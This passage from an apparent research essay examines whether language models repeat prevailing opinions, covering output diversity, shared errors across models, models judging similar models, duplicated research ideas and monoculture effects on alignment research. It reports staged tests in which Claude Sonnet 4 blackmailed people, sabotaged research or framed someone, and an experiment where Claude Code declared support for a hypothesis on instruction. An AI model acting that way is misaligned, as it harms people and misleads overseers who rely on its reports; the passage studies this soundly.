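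Much of the improvement comes from asking for a list. On the team's diversity scale for jokes, a direct request scored 30.0, a request for a plain list 58.8, and a request for a list with probabilities 62.5. The probabilities accounted for a larger share of the gain for poems, where the scores were 11.4, 18.3 and 21.9. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of them within 100 attempts with a plain request and 87.2% with probabilities. A smaller Llama model did slightly better with probabilities.

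Post-training thus seems to hide much of the variety in a model's opinions without destroying it. If a model gives the role-play explanation ten times in a row, an overseer could ask it for five positions and their probabilities. The answer would probably be closer to a summary of what people have written than to a judgment about who is right. A probability of 0.2 might mean that a fifth of writers hold the position or that it has a one-in-five chance of being true, so the prompt would have to specify which.

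### Opinions that developers train in on purpose

Developers also choose some of a model's opinions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and character that Anthropic wants Claude to have. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to create training data for future versions of itself, including rankings of possible responses. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite the document before Anthropic had published it. In an article described in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany complains that Anthropic gives little detail on how it uses the document in training.

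The constitution includes views about AI that many people dispute. Askell and colleagues call AI potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in history. They argue that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier. They think a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure. They would like Claude to share their "values and worries about AI", but they tell it that existing fears about AI models need not apply to Claude. A Claude model that expresses one of these opinions may be repeating its developer's view, regardless of what alignment researchers or the public think.

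Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed on political and social questions by default. Claude should provide balanced information, generally avoid unsolicited political opinions, and try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Anthropic also wants Claude to have a "strong prior towards conventional, expected behavior", but that instruction applies to Claude's actions, such as whether to report a suspected fraud, and not to its beliefs.

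Askell and colleagues hope that Claude will endorse the constitution's core values after careful reflection, both because this is good for Claude and because examined and endorsed values are more robust than imposed ones. These are reasons to want Claude's agreement, but they don't make that agreement evidence that the values are right. Other passages suggest giving it little weight as evidence. The constitution raises doubts about whether Claude's reports about itself are accurate, and Anthropic warns that models may acquire mistaken beliefs through training, "possibly without even being aware of this themselves". Askell and colleagues also don't want Claude's safety to depend on its accepting their reasoning. They write that people usually trust someone's judgment based on direct checks or a track record.

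The commentator hugobowne points out, in notes titled *Claude's Constitution*, that Claude can only assess the constitution through values that the constitution helped to instil. A model trained to endorse a document would probably endorse it whether or not it was right, so in Goldman's terms its endorsement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Its disagreement would be more informative, like the near-echo's rare dissent in the earlier example. Anthropic collects feedback from current Claude models and says it wants to know where they disagree. But the constitution encourages Claude to question and challenge it, so some of that disagreement could be trained in as well.

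Some of Anthropic's training research suggests that models learn from reasons as well as conclusions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in staged tests. They trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant did not take similar opportunities to misbehave. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced the rate to about 3%.

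This adds to the results of Tice and colleagues, who hadn't varied the reasons separately from the choices. But it compared more ethical reasoning with less ethical reasoning, not sound reasoning with unsound reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues themselves warn that a model trained on documents about the constitution may memorise it without internalising it.

Anthropic's researchers think Claude 4's safety training hadn't prepared it for the blackmail tests, so it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour even though they weren't about blackmail. Both results support the role-play explanation for these tests. But a later Claude model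 that gives the same explanation may have learned it from Anthropic's research, so its agreement wouldn't be an independent check.

### Balanced answers

A model trained to be even-handed may answer the role-playing question by saying that researchers disagree and setting out both sides. It might give this answer if it would otherwise repeat the prevailing view, if it had weighed the experiments and favoured one side, or if it had no leaning at all. An overseer can't tell from the answer which of these is true.

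Trained-in hedging also interferes with testing whether a model's opinion changes when the evidence changes. Suppose a model gives a balanced answer whenever it puts the probability that most misalignment is role-play between 20% and 80%. A strong new experiment could lower its estimate from 70% to 30% without changing its answer, and an overseer might wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the evidence. A thousand repetitive posts could also raise the estimate from 30% to 70%, and the overseer would see no sign that repetition had swayed the model.

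A balanced answer may be the right one. The evidence on role-play is mixed, so a model that considered it carefully could reasonably end up near 50%. It is also unclear how much a habit of balance on politics carries over to technical disputes in alignment. Asking for a number, as Kauk did, avoids the standard hedge, but the number may still reflect post-training if raters preferred moderate or familiar-looking estimates.

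### When a program checks the answer

Post-training can also lead a model away from familiar answers. If a program checks whether an answer is correct, the reward doesn't depend on what raters like, so the bonus for typical text disappears (*α* = 0). Suppose a pretrained model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts. With a reward of 1 for a correct proof, 0 for anything else and a *β* of 0.1, a model that fully optimized the training objective would give a correct proof about 96% of the time, however unusual the proof is.

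A model has to find a rare proof during training before it can earn a reward for it. When it keeps producing variants of the same solution, it rarely finds less common but better ones, and learning stalls, a problem that the training method in *PRISM* (2026) addresses. Earlier preference training that narrowed the model's answers could therefore make it harder for the model to discover something new in later training.

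Mathematics provides good evidence that models can produce results that weren't in their training text. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all announced advances. Companies disclose little about how they get such results, so the research group Epoch AI set up a public test with fixed rules. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how Bloom chose 68 difficult and interesting problems from 652 that were still open, all from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

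Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, disproving one conjecture with a counterexample after 15 hours and proving another after 16. The other four models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups, but most of the problems remained unsolved. Computing for all the attempts cost over $220,000, including roughly $20,000 for the main run.

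The models couldn't have copied these solutions, because nobody knew of any in August 2026 and the latest published knowledge cutoff among the tested models was June. They had no internet access either. They had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, so they may well have combined known methods in new ways, as human mathematicians do. The low score may also understate their ability, since writing a proof in Lean can be a large task. An 18-page proof of another Erdős conjecture took 1.2 million lines of Lean. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month.

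This is strong evidence against the idea that a language model can only repeat conclusions from its training text. It is weaker evidence about which part of training made the difference, since Epoch AI tested finished models. The models could also spend up to three days trying ideas in Lean and replacing those that failed. The result therefore shows that a model can find something new when it has a reliable way to reject its mistakes, but not how good its judgment would be without one.

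Good habits of reasoning may carry over from one kind of task to another. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. The conversations also led to better behaviour on a broader assessment. But both kinds of training taught models to act well, not to find the truth, and their contrasting results show that transfer depends heavily on the training material. Epoch AI's results don't address whether skill at proofs improves a model's opinions on questions that no program can check.

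Some parts of alignment research can be checked. A model could rerun the blackmail experiments with less dramatic prompts, and the results wouldn't depend on which explanation raters preferred. But someone would still have to decide what counts as role-playing and whether the new prompts had removed the cue. If developers rewarded a model for those decisions, they would have to rely on raters again, and the preference for familiar answers could return. In Epoch AI's main run, Lean separated Astra's two solutions from 66 failures. An overseer would have no equivalent tool for picking out the good answers from 68 well-written opinions on alignment, which could all look equally convincing.

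## How similar models' answers and research ideas are

If language models merely repeat a prevailing view, models from different developers should often give the same answer, because they share much of their training text. But they should also agree if each has worked out the right answer, so the similarity of their answers can't by itself show which explanation is correct.

### Answers to open-ended requests

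For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests, such as for a motto or a product description, from real chatbot conversations. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, and each model answered each one 50 times.

To compare the answers, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. If *a* and *b* are the lists for two answers, the cosine similarity of the answers is

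(*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

This measure is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated.

When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so an answer from another company's model was often almost as similar to a model's answer as that model's own next attempt. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both described a phone case with the phrase "with bold, eye-catching".

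Jiang and colleagues say the exact causes of the similarity between models "remain unclear", because developers don't disclose how they train their models. They suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text that other models wrote. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) reports that, in tasks where a model should answer at random, a leaning in one family's pretrained model predicted the answer that a separately developed family settled on after post-training. The leaning therefore seems to come from the task and the data, and post-training may then exaggerate it, as preference training can.

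Two answers to the same request can score 0.8 for similarity even when their ideas differ, because they share a subject and usually a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using answers from 43 of the original models. Pairs that met the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the team sorted the ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in Jiang and colleagues' test of a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat one another's ideas, but the raw scores exaggerate how much. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues now describe them as a reference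 for the scale and not as a matched baseline.

Of 2,150 model answers to a request for a metaphor involving time, 90% compared time to a river. It is hard to say whether people's answers would vary more, because people have made the same comparison since Heraclitus and neither team has a set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

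The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35% when requests were reworded, for example to tell the model to avoid whatever most language models would say. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

If models agree about whether misalignment is role-play, they may have all found the right answer. That can't explain their uniform answers when asked for a metaphor, because no metaphor is the correct one.

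### Shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines questions that two models both got wrong, since accurate models agree on right answers anyway. One of its datasets covers 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

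Models from the same developer shared more mistakes, but models from different developers shared mistakes too. In the four-option dataset, having the same developer added only about two percentage points to two models' rate of agreement on questions they both got wrong, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about five. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

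The comparison with random choice probably makes the models' mistakes look more connected than they are, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If a question has one plausible wrong answer and two implausible ones, people who get it wrong will tend to choose the same answer, even if they have never met. An error in the answer key would have a similar effect, since every model that gave the right answer would be marked as making the same mistake. Better models would be marked wrong in this way more often, which could explain some of the rise in shared mistakes with accuracy.

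Kim and colleagues' measure also leaves out how often two models go wrong on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, include this in a score that compares two models' agreement with the agreement their accuracy alone would produce:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For each question, the observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each chose according to the probabilities it assigned. The expected agreement is for two independent models that are just as accurate and spread their mistakes evenly. With *k* options per question, and accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is

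*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)/(*k* − 1)

The first term covers questions that both models get right, and the second covers those on which they happen to make the same mistake. (For accuracy, Goel and colleagues use the average probability a model gives to the correct option.) A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a score of 1 means that they always agree. The following invented example has four options per question:

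| Accuracy of each model | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | *κ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 33% | 0.55 |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 0.46 |

The two stronger models agree with each other more often than the two weaker ones do, but their accuracy explains most of that agreement. This measure discounts agreement due to accuracy, so by it the stronger pair is less alike than the weaker pair.

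Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both benchmarks, more accurate models had higher similarity scores. Harder questions accounted for little of the increase. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which suggests that post-training contributes to it. If newer models follow the same trend, asking several of them will provide fewer effectively independent opinions as they improve.

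These findings are about exam questions, and the models tested are now well over a year old. Nobody can calculate the score for opinions about role-playing, because the expected agreement depends on the models' accuracy, which is unknown.

### When a model judges a similar model

A model that checks another's answers without an answer key will mark any mistake it shares as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. The judges underrated more accurate models, since a judge gives no credit for a right answer that it mistakes for a wrong one.

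Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure how similar each judge was to each model. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

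More accurate models tend to be more similar to a good judge, so we should expect some correlation between similarity and high marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, that correlation still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. This doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher marks. To show that, the researchers would need to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, and they don't know how to do that.

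Training experiments provide some of the best evidence that differences between models are useful. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones. The larger models generally improved more on tasks where the larger and smaller models had made different mistakes before training.

A grader would usually rate an opinion on alignment for quality rather than correctness. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers to open-ended requests and compared them with ratings by language models. The models' ratings matched the human ones less well when people disagreed with one another or when the answers were of similar quality. The second result is partly to be expected, because any two raters will correlate less when the answers differ little in quality. Still, an overseer who has a model grade ten essays on role-playing should worry that the model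 may favour essays that share its blind spots, and that it may be least reliable where thoughtful people disagree.

### Duplicates among research ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a language-model agent generated 4,000 ideas for research on language models, of which only 200 (5%) were not duplicates. Later batches contained fewer and fewer new ideas, until the number of distinct ideas almost stopped growing.

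The researchers counted an idea as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any earlier idea on the same topic was above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues' results show that different ideas can also score above 0.8, although their percentages may not apply to research proposals or to other embedding models. Even a small error rate would matter because the researchers compared each idea with many others. If 1% of pairs of different ideas scored above 0.8, and the errors were independent, a new idea would have an 87% chance of matching at least one of 200 earlier ones. Some of the 3,800 ideas counted as duplicates may therefore have been new.

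The method of generating ideas also affects how varied they are. *Nova* (2024) had a model plan its literature searches in repeated rounds and got 3.4 times as many unique, novel ideas as without this planning. *Nova* also quotes the earlier study's finding that judges rated the language model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. A reader may be impressed by one such idea but would have to read a hundred to notice how few distinct ideas there are.

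A newer paper, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), supports the general finding without depending on the 0.8 threshold. The researchers started from published papers, reconstructed the earlier work behind each one, and asked language models what they would do next. They then sorted the ideas by type of research gap and type of contribution. The models' ideas covered a substantially narrower range than those in the papers. A few models could hardly be expected to match the variety of the thousands of people with different training who wrote those papers, but that is the right comparison for anyone considering replacing many researchers with a few models.

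Using several models may not restore the variety. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts meant to get models out of habitual ways of thinking. Some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the ideas from different models still resembled one another and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

### What automated researchers try

An agent that runs its own experiments has a better reason to repeat itself, because it can learn which methods work. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), two agents explored designs for a machine-learning system. When the second agent started, its choices were quite different from the first one's, with a divergence of 0.48 (0 means identical). The figure later fell to about 0.13 as both agents came to favour the component that performed best, so their similarity is no reason to suspect copying.

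The closest evidence on alignment research is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). In ten runs, agents looked for ways to fix known alignment failures, and the researchers sorted every proposed method into one of seven to ten families taken from the literature on that failure. Most runs narrowed to a single family partway through, but those on privacy, faithfulness and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) kept exploring to the end. On average, the narrower phase contributed about a fifth of the final score. The agents were still improving after settling on a family, though it isn't clear whether a wider search would have improved the score more.

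*Beneath the Diff* (2026) reports that an agent's methods became less varied as it worked on one task. Between its 30th and 300th attempts, their variety fell from the equivalent of 5.8 equally common kinds of change to 3.3, while its descriptions of the changes became more like commonly published writing on machine learning. This is consistent with the agent falling back on what it had read, but the researchers caution that the resemblance doesn't establish that. The agent may have settled on methods that worked, and those methods may be common in the literature because they work.

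A measure of surface variety stayed between 0.66 and 0.68 throughout, so someone who monitored only how different the changes looked would have noticed nothing. An overseer could likewise mistake ten differently worded essays for independent support for the role-play explanation when they all rely on one argument.

### Varied methods and consistent results

Some agents vary their methods much more. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human research teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent completed 20 separate runs, in which it planned the analysis, wrote the code and drew a conclusion. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates and Codex 359, compared with 342 from a random sample of 20 human teams.

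The team recorded which of 174 possible decisions each analysis made, such as which countries to include. It calculated the overlap between pairs of analyses by dividing the number of decisions they shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them.

| Pair of analyses | Median overlap |
|---|---|
| Two by human teams | about 0.45 |
| Two by Claude Code | about 0.45 |
| Two by Codex | 0.70 |
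| Claude Code and Codex | 0.55 |
| Codex and a human team | 0.45 |
| Claude Code and a human team | 0.38 |

By this measure, Claude Code's analyses varied as much as those of the human teams. According to the abstract, Codex also matched human diversity, but this is truer of the number of analyses it ran than of their content, which was much more alike. The two agents also resembled each other more than either resembled the human teams. Claude Code tried an average of 53 analyses per run, so some of its variety comes from trying many options within each run, and twenty runs that all worked through the same long list would also look diverse in this table.

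Both agents nonetheless found an average effect of practically zero, and their estimates had much the same distribution as the human ones on most outcomes. Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in two of 20 runs and Codex in three of 20, compared with eight of 72 human teams. The agents could search the web, so they might have come across the published findings. But their estimates came from running code on data, so simple repetition is unlikely to explain them.

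The written conclusions were easier to change. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but it declared support for the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from two. Codex's count rose from three to five. Telling the agents that they personally believed the hypothesis had little effect on either agent.

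This result covers only one question in social science, and the instruction that changed Claude Code's conclusions was very blunt. For alignment research, it is still a reason to look at an agent's analyses separately from its conclusion. An agent might reanalyse the blackmail experiments in 50 different ways and still write the conclusion about role-play that its user wanted.

### Political questions on which models disagree

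Models don't always agree, even when asked directly for an opinion. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 political issues, wording each question three ways and taking the majority answer. All nine took the same side on 11 issues, such as whether women should have equal rights and whether Ukraine was justified in its war with Russia. (The paper's introduction gives eight, but its table of results shows 11.) The models were most divided over whether demands for democracy had set off the Arab Spring, with five answering yes and four answering no.

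On most of the other issues, only one or two models dissented. Only DeepSeek, from a Chinese company, sided with the Chinese government on minority rights, Xinjiang and the South China Sea. It may have been following a different prevailing view from the other eight, so its dissent is weak evidence that it reasoned through the issues.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 were the only pair of models to take the same side on all 24 issues, even though GPT-5 is more capable. Shared training data or the company's post-training could explain the match. It is also less surprising because on 22 of the 24 issues, at least seven of the nine models agreed. The two models did respond differently to a short opposing argument, which changed GPT-4o's stance on two issues and GPT-5's on three.

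The language of the question had a larger effect. Alali and colleagues asked about seven disputes in the languages of both sides, and the models' stances reversed in 37% of cases. GPT-4o-mini supported Greece's claim to disputed Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish. Alali and colleagues think the models give the position that prevails in the training text for each language. The answers may also have been sycophantic, matching the view expected of a Greek or Turkish user, but neither explanation would justify changing the answer.

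Alignment research is written mostly in English, so language is unlikely to divide models' opinions on role-playing in the same way. But the difference between the forum posts and the machine-learning papers could divide them, because a question phrased in one group's vocabulary might bring out that group's view.

### Telling shared reasoning from shared repetition

Two models that are each right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree on 90.5% of yes-or-no questions, while two models that copy the same literature will agree on all of them. It would be hard to tell which pair is which just from how often they agree on a few dozen questions.

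They differ much more on questions where the prevailing view in the training text turned out to be wrong. The figures below are for yes-or-no questions, and assume that the independent models are just as accurate on those questions as on any others:

| Pair of models | Agreement on all questions | Both wrong where the prevailing view was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two echoes | 100% | 100% |
| Independent, each 80% accurate | 68% | 4% |
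| Independent, each 95% accurate | 90.5% | 0.25% |

Models may also share a mistake because a question is misleading enough that even a careful reasoner could get it wrong, rather than because they are repeating the training text. A researcher could check this by giving the questions and the relevant evidence to capable people who haven't read the literature. If they make the same mistake as the models, the question is probably misleading. If they mostly answer correctly while the models make the same mistake as the literature, the models are more likely to be repeating what they read.

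Researchers already have part of the data for this comparison. Kim's and Goel's teams know which wrong answers models share, but they didn't measure how often those answers appear in the training text. Someone could measure this for a model with a published corpus, such as OLMo. The comparison would still be difficult in alignment, because few questions there have settled answers.

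## What happens to minority views when many researchers use the same models

A conventional answer from a language model may do little harm to one researcher, but it can do more harm to a field if most of its members get the same answer. Progress partly depends on some people pursuing ideas that their colleagues think are wrong.

### Why a field gains from unpopular positions

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide its members among rival approaches. Each extra researcher usually adds less to an approach's chance of success than the one before. A community can therefore do better if some people work on an approach it considers less promising, even though each of them would choose the favourite on the evidence alone. Kitcher argued that motives such as wanting credit can help, since a researcher on a neglected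 approach competes with fewer people for it.

Suppose 100 alignment researchers disagree about why models blackmail people in staged tests. Seventy think the models are role-playing, 20 think they are pursuing goals of their own, and 10 think they are seeking reward. Each person works on the explanation he or she favours. Suppose also that these numbers match the evidence, so the explanations have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and that *n* people working on the correct explanation have a 1 − 0.95^*n* chance of establishing it. (All these figures are invented.) With *a*, *b* and *c* people on the three explanations, the field's chance of establishing the correct one is

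0.7(1 − 0.95^*a*) + 0.2(1 − 0.95^*b*) + 0.1(1 − 0.95^*c*)

Now suppose 60 of the researchers start using a language model that always gives the majority answer, and they accept that answer. If the 60 are representative of the whole group, 42 of them already favoured role-play, and the other 18 switch to it. The split changes from 70/20/10 to 88/8/4.

| Researchers on each explanation | Field's chance of establishing the correct one |
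|---|---|
| 54 / 30 / 16 (the best possible split) | 87% |
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 85% |
| 88 / 8 / 4 | 78% |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 70% |

The field's chance falls by seven percentage points, even though each of the 18 researchers has moved to the most likely explanation. It falls because they changed what they work on. If they had changed their minds about role-play but kept testing their old explanations, the chance would have stayed at 85%.

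The switch also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. An outsider who counts heads will find 88% agreement instead of 70%, but the 18 converts, like the guru's followers, add no evidence. The effect can build up if the next model learns from what these 100 people write. If a newly drawn 60 of them follow that model, the split becomes about 95/3/2. Small groups can disappear in the first round. When only three people in the field hold a view, there is a 21% chance that all three are among the first 60 adopters. On many alignment questions, only a handful of people have written anything.

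Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, studied how fast a community should reach agreement. In his model in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), researchers choose between methods whose success rates they don't know. They use whichever looks better so far, and learn from their own results and those of their contacts. A run of bad luck can lead everyone to drop the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

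Suppose a new method works 60% of the time, the old one works 50% of the time, and researchers drop the new one if it fails in more than half of its first trials. A community that pools 20 trials will drop it 13% of the time. If two groups run 10 trials each without sharing results, each group will drop it 17% of the time, but both will do so only 3% of the time. However, the groups will disagree 28% of the time and then need longer to decide which method is better. A language model that gives everyone the same summary of the evidence makes a field more like the pooled community.

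In later simulations, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found that limiting communication helps only under fairly narrow conditions, mainly when the better option is hard to identify. Many alignment questions probably meet that condition.

### What publication records show

The largest study of AI and the range of scientific research is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which Nature later accepted. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model trained to identify papers that used AI found 310,957, or 0.75% of the total, and its choices agreed well with those of human experts.

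The team measured the range of topics the papers covered by drawing batches of them and using an embedding model to calculate each batch's spread. The median spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of their subfields.

Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds" around popular topics. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. If AI caused even part of that advantage, individual scientists would have good reason to adopt it regardless of its effect on the range of topics studied.

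These figures compare two groups of papers, so they don't show that science as a whole became 4.63% narrower. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so it could hardly have narrowed science that much yet. Part of the gap may come from vocabulary, because papers that all mention neural networks will look somewhat alike whatever they are about. The drop in mutual citation could reflect methods spreading across fields. The papers citing an AI paper covered 3.46% more ground than those citing a non-AI paper, and a geologist and a biologist who borrow the same method have little reason to cite each other.

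Another of the team's arguments that researchers' work overlaps rests on a comparison of papers that cited the same source. The closest pair that didn't cite each other was much closer than the closest pair that did. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sample contained about ten times as many pairs that didn't cite each other, and the closest pair in a larger group tends to be closer.

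Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish causation. They found that how much AI researchers used on a topic was related to the amount of available data, but had almost no connection with the topic's popularity, impact or funding. So the narrowing they measured probably has little to do with models repeating opinions. Most of the AI in their sample was older tools, such as image classifiers, which don't express opinions, and they call their results for the period of language models preliminary. For alignment, the finding is mainly a warning that AI draws work towards questions with plenty of data.

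*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Research that used AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and on both short-term and long-term citations, though much depended on how the researchers used it. The two studies needn't conflict, because papers can each differ from earlier work and still resemble one another. Similarly, judges found language models' research ideas novel even though most of the ideas were duplicates of one another.

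Language models could also narrow a field by sending everyone to the same papers. For *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2024), Algaba and colleagues removed the references from machine-learning papers and asked models to fill them in. The models' suggestions resembled the real references but leaned more towards highly cited work, even after the team accounted for the papers' age and where they appeared. The models worked from memory, and a model that searches the literature might do better. A highly cited paper may also be the right one to cite. But a researcher who relied on such suggestions would be less likely to find an objection that few people had noticed.

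### Sameness of people and sameness of methods

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) draws on Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett's distinction between a "monoculture of knowers", whose members all see the world from a similar standpoint, and a "monoculture of knowing", whose members may differ a great deal but all do research in the same way. Messeri and Crockett think AI tools encourage the second by favouring methods that are quantitative and easy to reuse. They also warn of an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which researchers believe they are considering every possibility but consider only those that suit their tools.

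If a hundred researchers all asked one model to design their blackmail experiments, they would create a monoculture of knowing, even if they disagreed about role-play. Every experiment might then share a flaw that none of the researchers would have introduced alone. If a laboratory replaced the researchers with a hundred copies of the model, it would also create a monoculture of knowers, and there might be nobody left with a reason to look for the flaw.

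Fazelpour and colleagues built a simulation to find out when sameness of method does harm. Each of 100 research teams has a strategy made up of 20 yes-or-no decisions. The strategy's quality is

*f* = (*φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + … + *φ*₂₀) / 20

where each *φ* is the contribution of one decision, which depends on that decision and on either five or nine of the others. For instance, running a blackmail test 10,000 times instead of 100 is worth little if the scenario gives the game away. Because of such links, a team can reach a strategy that no single change would improve, even though a much better one exists.

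In each round, a team copies its most successful contact, changes one decision within its own expertise, or asks an AI. It keeps the change only if its strategy improves. The AI can advise on 10 of the 20 decisions, and in the basic version it recommends the choices the community's best team is making on those 10. The researchers varied how often teams asked the AI, how much expertise they had, and how independent the AI's 10 decisions were of the other 10. They ran each combination 1,000 times and compared it with a community that had no AI.

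The AI reduced the variety of strategies during the search in every setting, by 25% on average. Variety was measured during the search because nearly all the communities eventually settled on a single strategy. Whether this reduction did harm depended mostly on how separate the two sets of decisions were. When they were largely separate, teams lost variety by dropping worse options, and light or moderate use of the AI led to better final strategies. When the two sets depended heavily on each other, the AI helped little at best, and heavy use made the final strategies worse. Advice that suited the best team often didn't suit the team that asked for it, so that team had wasted a round it could have spent exploring.

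Teams with expertise in only five of the decisions kept a small benefit from the AI, while teams with expertise in 15 improved quickly at first but often ended up worse off than similar teams without it. If this holds in alignment research, uniform advice will help newcomers more than it helps a group of experienced researchers.

The simulation leaves out the problem that matters most for opinions, which is that bad advice can create false beliefs. Its teams always know at once whether a change has improved their strategy, so bad advice can only waste their time. Fazelpour and colleagues point out that the harm would probably be greater in real science, where it may take years to discover that a recommendation was bad. Their AI also recommends what has worked best so far, whereas a model that simply repeated the prevailing view would recommend what is most common, whether or not it worked.

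Andrew Peterson's model in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) deals more directly with beliefs. In it, people learn either by sampling the full range of knowledge or by using a cheaper AI source that leaves out the extremes. In his main version, making the AI source 20% cheaper left public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as they were with no discount. Peterson assumed that the AI omits rare knowledge, so his result shows what could follow from that omission, not how often real AI systems make it. People in the model can also notice when rare knowledge is valuable and return to the fuller source. Researchers could do the same if someone has kept working on the neglected idea long enough for them to see its value.

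### What automated alignment researchers propose

The most direct evidence on alignment research comes from Anthropic. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on the ten runs mentioned earlier, in which agents looked for ways to fix ten known failures, including sycophancy, deception and power-seeking.

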